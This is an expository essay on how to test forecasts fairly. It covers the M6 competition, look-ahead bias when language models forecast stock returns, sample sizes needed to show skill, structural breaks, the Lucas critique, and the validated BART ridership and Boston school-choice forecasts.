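*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that replaced backtests with forecasts made in advance. Starting in March 2022, entrants submitted forecasts and a portfolio every four weeks, twelve times in all, covering 50 large American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). Each submission was due on the Sunday before the period started. Prizes totalled $300,000.

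A forecast consisted of five probabilities for each asset, one for each fifth of the ranking by return over the next four weeks. The organizers scored it with the ranked probability score,

RPS = (1/5) × Σ (F_j − O_j)², summed over j = 1 to 5

where F_j is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in fifth j or lower, and O_j is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. The benchmark forecast gave every fifth a probability of 20 per cent and scored 0.16 on average. For portfolios, the benchmark held equal amounts of all 100 assets, and the measure was return divided by risk.

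| Of the 163 teams that entered from the start | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the benchmark forecast | 38 | 23.3% |
| Beat the benchmark portfolio | 47 | 28.8% |
| Beat both | 11 | 6.7% |

If success at the two tasks had been unrelated, 6.7 per cent would have managed both (28.8 per cent of 23.3 per cent). Better forecasters were thus no more likely than anyone else to hold a better portfolio.

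*Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) offers a good explanation. Individual stocks move more than funds, so they finish more often in both the top and the bottom fifth. Suppose a stock has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in each of these, a 15 per cent chance for each of the second and fourth fifths, and a 10 per cent chance for the middle. A forecaster who gives exactly those probabilities will average a score of 0.183 on this stock, compared with 0.188 for the benchmark forecast. The forecaster therefore beats the benchmark without knowing whether to buy or sell the stock.

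The portfolios showed little sign of skill either. If each of the 148 teams that chose its own portfolio had an even chance of beating the benchmark in any month, about 11 should have beaten it in nine or more of the twelve months. Only four did, and the best beat it in eleven. The organizers acknowledge that one year is still a short test. Many teams also lost interest, and 39 of the 163 never updated their first submission. But the organizers counted every entrant, including those who gave up, so nobody could hide a bad record.

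### Language models that already know the answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, create a new form of look-ahead bias. A researcher might give a model trained on text up to 2024 some company news from 2019 and ask whether the share price will rise. The training text may include what happened next, and telling the model to ignore everything after 2019 doesn't remove that information.

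A backtest is spoiled if the model has memorized even a small share of the outcomes. A model that has memorized one outcome in ten and has even odds of being right on the rest will be right 55 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 forecasts, that would look like clear evidence of skill. Withholding recent prices from the researcher doesn't help, because the outcomes are already stored in the model.

The simplest check compares results before and after the model's training cutoff. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) did this for forecasts of company investment based on transcripts of company discussions. Before the cutoff, the forecasts worked better where the model's training data was more likely to include the outcome. After the cutoff, this advantage was no longer significant. That is weak evidence, because the measure of this likelihood was then close to zero for every company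 and could hardly have explained differences in how well the forecasts worked. The more important result is that the forecasts still had some predictive power after the cutoff, so the model had extracted useful information from the transcripts.

A second method hides the company's name so that the model can't recall what happened to it. In 2023 Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin removed company names from news headlines and had a model judge whether each headline was good or bad for the company. Trading on the anonymous headlines worked better than trading on the originals, even for years within the training data. They concluded that what the model had learned about well-known companies distorted its reading of the news, and that this hurt the results more than remembering outcomes helped them. Hiding the name may not be enough for longer documents, since a description of a product or a merger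 can also identify the company.

Training a model only on text from before the forecast period keeps it from learning the outcomes in advance. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) with a different cutoff year. To check for later text in the training data, the paper tests how well each model predicts text from different years. The 2020 model's predictions grew steadily worse for text written after that year, as expected if it had seen no later text. The paper also compares forecasts of stock returns from models that could not have known the outcome with forecasts from models that could. Knowledge of later years improved the apparent results for most of the model families. ChronoGPT, another family of dated models, was an exception, but its forecasts were weak in any case. These models are far smaller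 than the leading commercial ones, so their results may understate what a larger model could do if trained on the same text.

Live tests avoid the problem completely, but telling skill from luck takes a long time. In late 2025, LiveTradeBench had 21 language models manage portfolios at current prices for 50 days. Models that ranked highly as general chatbots did not reliably trade better. But over such a short period, an annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of more than 2. For a single portfolio with a true ratio of 0.5, it would take about 16 years to show that the ratio is above zero by the usual margin of two standard errors. Developers replace their models every few months, so a useful record would have to follow a fixed procedure through many successive models, or score separate forecasts for a large number of stocks.

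## Where advance forecasts fail as a test

Even if a forecaster words a forecast exactly, dates it honestly and reports every result, the outcome can still mislead people about the model, most often because there are too few outcomes to judge by. Confirming that a trading strategy works can take 16 years, and most forecasts of house prices would need far longer.

### How many forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether prices will rise or fall and is right 60 per cent of the time in the long run, while a guesser is right 50 per cent of the time. A reasonable test would let a guesser pass only 5 per cent of the time and this forecaster 80 per cent of the time. Over n independent forecasts, the guesser's hit rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, and the forecaster's has one of √(0.6 × 0.4)/√n, or 0.49/√n. The pass mark must be 1.645 standard deviations above 0.5 for the guesser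 and 0.842 below 0.6 for the forecaster:

0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.6 − 0.842 × 0.49/√n

This gives √n = (0.8225 + 0.4126)/0.1, or about 12.35, so n is 153. A hit rate of 55 per cent would take 617 forecasts, 70 per cent would take 37, and 80 per cent would take 15.

London's house prices peaked in 1974, 1979, 1989 and around the end of 2007, or about once every 11 years. At that pace, a test that needs 153 peaks would take about 1,700 years. Testing even a forecaster who was right 80 per cent of the time would take 165 years.

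Adding cities strengthens the test less than it seems to, because their prices tend to turn together. If the results for any two of m cities have a correlation of ρ, all m results provide only as much evidence as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty cities are equivalent to 1.96 independent results, and adding more cities can never raise that number above 2. The forecasts described so far have the same problem.

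| Forecasts | Number | Separate outcomes, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Nikkei in 1999 and S&P 500 in 2002 | 2 | 2 |
| House-price falls in the western US, London and Dublin | 3 | 1 |
| Financial Bubble Experiment, first round | 4 | 4 at most |
| Financial Bubble Experiment, end dates in the third round | 25 | 6 |
| Monthly changes in Las Vegas house-price growth | 486 | 18 |

Stock returns can be measured every month, but they are very noisy. Suppose a predictor has a true monthly R-squared of 0.5 per cent, which would be valuable to an investor. In a regression on n months, the t-statistic of its slope averages about √(n × 0.005). To meet the same standards of 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, that average has to reach 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.487, so n must be 2.487²/0.005, which is about 1,240 months, or 103 years. American data going back to 1927 cover almost that long, but researchers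 have already searched them many times. A test that began today on new data would end around 2130. Comparing the model's squared errors with those of the historical average would take about four times as long, even if the forecaster knew the true slope from the start.

A precise forecast makes each outcome more informative. If luck would put the price inside the stated range only one time in twenty, three independent successes in a row would happen by luck once in 8,000 attempts. A single large miss can also be informative, so it is much easier to show that a bold model is wrong than that a cautious one is right. For example, it does not take 153 forecasts to reject a curve that put Hong Kong's prices at 51 per cent of their peak when they were at 126 per cent.

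### When a true model loses to "no change"

The econometricians David Hendry and Michael Clements have spent decades studying why economic forecasts fail so often. Hendry at first blamed badly formulated models, but later found this explanation incomplete. *Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) sets out a framework to explain both these failures and the results of forecasting competitions, in which simple methods often do well. Much of their work concerns structural breaks, lasting changes in the relationships a model describes. A model that includes the true causes of a price should eventually forecast better than one that leaves them out if averages and variances stay constant, but it may not after a break.

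Suppose the ratio of house prices to rents tends to return to 20, closing half of any gap each year. A model that uses this exact equation will have squared errors about a quarter smaller than those of a "no change" forecast. Then a permanent fall in interest rates raises the normal ratio to 26 without the forecaster knowing. The table leaves out random noise.

| Year after the break | Actual ratio | Model's forecast | Model's error | Error of "no change" |
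|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 21.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The model is right that the ratio returns to a normal level and about how fast it does so. But over the four years it repeatedly forecasts a fall that doesn't happen, and its out-of-sample R-squared is −2.0. A forecast of "no change" uses no economics but is much more accurate, because it starts each year from the latest price.

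A false model can produce the same run of errors as a structural break, so anyone whose forecast fails can blame a break. The failure of Campbell and Shiller's 1996 warning about share prices, for example, could mean that the normal level of valuations had risen, or that prices were never tied to that level as closely as the regressions implied. Forecasters can test a claimed break by publishing the new normal level, keeping the rest of the model unchanged, and forecasting again.

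Clements and Hendry (2005), in *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance*, conclude that forecasting success is not a good way to evaluate models in general. Their example is a 1998 paper by Alan Carruth, Mark Hooker and Andrew Oswald, who took the good forecasts of their unemployment model as support for efficiency-wage theory, which holds that employers pay more than they have to because better-paid workers work harder. But a quite different theory might lead to the same equation, and the forecasts would then support both equally.

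A failed forecast doesn't seem enough to refute a theory, but it still matters to someone deciding whether to buy a house. If structural breaks are common enough to ruin a model's forecasts, the buyer shouldn't rely on those forecasts, however well the model describes the past.

People may also trust a false model because it forecasts well. If a break has a 1 in 15 chance of occurring each year, a ten-year test has about an even chance of containing none ((14/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50). In a decade without a break, a rule that prices will keep growing at last year's rate may forecast better than every serious model. Roehner (2010), in *Fifteen years of econophysics*, similarly criticizes government economists' short-term forecasts as extrapolation, which works if nothing new happens but shows no understanding of mechanisms.

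### The Lucas critique

A government can cause a break by changing its policy. The Lucas critique, made by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976, is that equations estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on the policy they expect.

Suppose home buyers care about the average mortgage rate over the next ten years. In the past, every cut of one percentage point lasted at least ten years, and prices rose by 5 per cent each time. A researcher would estimate that a one-point cut raises prices by 5 per cent. If the central bank then announces a cut that will last only two years, the ten-year average falls by just 0.2 points, and prices should rise by about 1 per cent. The old equation fitted perfectly and is wrong by a factor of five, although buyers haven't changed at all. (Publishing a forecast can have a similar effect, as it probably did when traders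 copied stock-picking rules from journals.)

Many economists responded by building structural models, with which they try to estimate people's underlying preferences and work out from those how people would behave under a new policy. Forecasts can test whether preferences are stable enough for this.

### Scoring a forecast that has conditions

Wars, pandemics and government rescues can make a forecast fail without showing that its model is wrong. Roehner thinks that physicists have paid too little attention to such forces. He compares them to the small voltage at the gate of a transistor, which controls a much larger current. Unless researchers identify and estimate these forces, he writes, "it makes little sense to study endogenous effects" (those that arise inside the market). By this standard, the escape clause in his own Hong Kong forecast was too vague.

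A usable condition on a forecast specifies a published figure, a threshold and a date, so that anyone can check whether it has been met. For example, a forecast might lapse if the average mortgage rate rises by more than two percentage points before the end of 2028. The forecaster should also report how many have lapsed, since three successes mean less if nine other forecasts lapsed. The condition has to be separate from the outcome being forecast. "Unless there is a financial crisis" is a poor condition for a house-price forecast because a collapse in house prices can cause a financial crisis, so the condition would cancel the forecast in some of the cases that matter most.

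Publishing the whole equation in advance and putting in the actual inputs later is often a better test than publishing only a forecast. Suppose a forecaster's equation says that real house prices will rise by 2 per cent if mortgage rates stay the same, and by 4 percentage points less for every point that rates rise. The forecaster expects rates to rise by half a point, so the published forecast is no change. Rates then rise by two points, and prices fall by 7 per cent. The published forecast missed by 7 points, but with the actual rate the equation gives −6 per cent and misses by only 1. Most of the error therefore came from the forecast of mortgage rates.

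If prices had fallen by only 1 per cent, the published forecast would have looked excellent, but only because two errors cancelled out. With the actual rate, the equation would have missed by 5 points.

Both the score of the forecast as issued and the score of the equation rerun with the actual values of its inputs are worth reporting. The first shows how useful the forecast was to someone who relied on it, and the second is a better test of the equation. Meese and Rogoff used the second, so errors in predicting the inputs could not explain why the exchange-rate models failed. The forecaster must still choose the equation and its input variables beforehand, which rules out a change like Zhou and Sornette's switch from dollars to pounds.

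### Roehner's pendulum

Roehner's 2010 paper also offers a broader defence of models that can't predict dates. He argues that forecasts fail in any system with a lot of noise, including ones that scientists understand well. Physicists know how the atmosphere works, but the weather is still hard to predict. Astronomers can predict eclipses decades ahead because planets and moons are subject to little noise. His own example from the social sciences is fertility, where American government demographers had good data but made four ten-year forecasts between 1950 and 1972 that were wrong by 50 to 100 per cent.

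Because of noise, one failed forecast proves little, but noise only makes the test slower. Daily weather forecasting produces 153 forecasts in five months, so skill soon shows even though consecutive days are not fully independent. House price forecasts are harder to test because prices are noisy and also move in very long cycles.

Roehner says that most predictions in physics are "structural", meaning they concern what will happen in a new place or under new conditions. His example is a Foucault pendulum, whose plane of swing slowly turns because the Earth rotates. Once physicists understand it in a few cities, they can predict its behaviour in any other. Each day the plane turns by 360 degrees times the sine of the latitude, which is about 240 degrees in Rome, 67 in Thanjavur in southern India, and 200 in Sydney, where it turns in the opposite direction.

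Such a prediction can be tested on existing data that the researcher hasn't seen. For example, a researcher could work out a rule from house prices in ten cities and test it on an eleventh. Roehner's rule that expensive property rises by a larger multiple in a boom is a prediction of this kind, and the prices of large flats in Hong Kong contradicted it.

Physicists have to use a long pendulum with a nearly spherical weight, or other effects will swamp the one they want to see. Roehner wants economists to filter their cases in the same way. Someone studying speculation, for instance, should leave out a country town where prices doubled because a new industry arrived. He reports that economists always told him this was arbitrary. Filtering needn't be arbitrary if the researcher sets the rules for leaving out cases before seeing how they turn out. Richmond and Roehner set their rules for house-price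 peaks afterwards, so the economists' objection applies to them.

### Economists' forecasts for a new railway

Roehner also says that physicists have offered many predictions for house prices and shares, but he is wrong that economists "do not usually offer predictions". Economists often predict what would happen under a policy that doesn't exist yet, which is close to what Roehner means by a structural prediction. However, they seldom check the results. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke complained in 2010 that many studies of particular industries made such forecasts "without a clear foundation in experience".

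The most famous forecast that economists did check was for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's electric railway. While it was under construction, the economist Daniel McFadden set out to predict how many people would use it to get to work. His model gives each way of travelling a score V, based on its cost, its travel time and other features. The probability that a person chooses option i is

e^(V_i) / Σ e^(V_j), summed over all the options j

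If driving scores 1 and the bus scores 0, the model predicts that people drive for 73 per cent of trips. A new train that also scores 0 would take 21 per cent of trips and reduce driving to 58 per cent. The weights on cost and time come from people's existing choices, so the model can score a train that nobody has ridden.

McFadden recalled in Access Magazine that the official forecast was that the BART railway would carry 15 per cent of work trips, while his team forecast 6.3 per cent and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2. BART also greatly overestimated its total ridership, forecasting 258,500 riders in 1975 when it had 131,400, according to Access Magazine (2016).

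The match looks weaker in the detailed results. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) took a model fitted to the choices of 771 workers before BART opened and applied it to workers surveyed afterwards.

| Share of work trips, % | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART, walking to the station | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, taking a bus to the station | 0.8 | 0.9 |
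| BART, driving to the station | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| All BART | 12.3 | 6.8 |
| All BART, with walking to the station left out | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The full model predicted nearly twice as many BART trips as people made. The well-known figures of 6.3 and 6.2 match the last row, for which Train removed the option of walking to the station and the four people who had chosen it. He did this because the later data showed that people disliked something about walking to BART that the model didn't measure. He could learn this only after the railway opened, so the close match is partly accommodation. Train also calculated the predictions from the people and travel times in the later sample, which makes this a conditional test with actual inputs. Some of those inputs were wrong, because the walking times to bus stops came from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines nobody had built.

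The sample was small as well. The percentages imply that the 6.2 per cent represents only 39 of 631 people, so its standard error is about one percentage point, and a match to within 0.1 points needed some luck. McFadden wrote that his team had been "lucky to be so accurate", in a passage quoted in Pathak and Shi's *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (2017). He also said in Access Magazine that they had been partly right for the wrong reasons. Using other data, McCarthy (1982) found that the weights in a model fitted before BART still held afterwards, and that the model predicted fairly well once he had updated it to allow for BART. This is good evidence that preferences were stable, but a forecaster in 1972 could not have made the update.

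### Boston's schools

The economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi ran a stricter test in Boston. They believed it was the first since BART in which researchers published such forecasts before a reform and then checked them. In 2014 the city changed which schools each family could apply to. A typical applicant for the first kindergarten year lost sixteen options, kept nine and gained three. Pathak and Shi posted their forecasts that January in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014), before they had any data on the new choices.

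*How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* compared a choice model like McFadden's with a simple rule that needs no estimation. Under this rule, children stay at their current school or join a sibling if they can, and other families prefer schools in a higher official quality tier and, within a tier, the nearest. The table comes from the results in the paper's 2018 version. Each error is the square root of the sum of squared errors across 14 neighbourhoods, so 15 points means about 4 points in a typical neighbourhood.

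| Combined error | Choice model | Simple rule | Choice model, actual applicants | Simple rule, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year: chance of a place at a good school, points | 13 | 26 | 5 | 22 |
| First year: children without a place | 22 | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| Second year: chance of a place at a good school, points | 15 | 13 | 12 | 22 |
| Second year: children without a place | 41 | 34 | 14 | 15 |

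The choice model forecast clearly better than the simple rule for the first kindergarten year. For the second year, it did worse on two of the three measures and only slightly better on the third, the distance to school. This weakness did not show up in a backtest on the year before the reform, where the choice model's error for the chance of a good second-year place was 5 points and the simple rule's was 31.

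Most of the error came from the forecast of who would apply. Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children to continue from the first year to the second, with a standard error of 30, but the actual number was 2,051. They had misunderstood how the city assigned these children. They also expected 31 per cent of second-year applicants to be English learners, but the figure was 15 per cent after a different city office changed the language test. When they put in the actual applicants and kept the choice model's weights the same, the model beat the simple rule on every measure. The simple rule had done well for the second year because two of its errors cancelled out.

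This is a fair defence of the choice model, because the weights were fixed before the reform and anyone with the city's records can count the applicants. Pathak and Shi also re-estimated the weights from the new choices. Some weights, including the one on distance, changed noticeably, but the new weights predicted places no better than the old ones. The Lucas critique therefore mattered little here, even though the city had changed both the options and how it presented them.

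None of this would have helped the city, which had to choose a plan before it knew who would apply. Pathak and Shi compared eight possible plans in pairs and counted how often a forecast picked the wrong one. They took the choice model with the new weights and the actual applicants as the correct answer. With the old weights and the actual applicants, the choice model was wrong in 5 per cent of comparisons. With the previous year's applicants, the best data the city could have had, the choice model was wrong in 16 per cent and the simple rule in 32 per cent.
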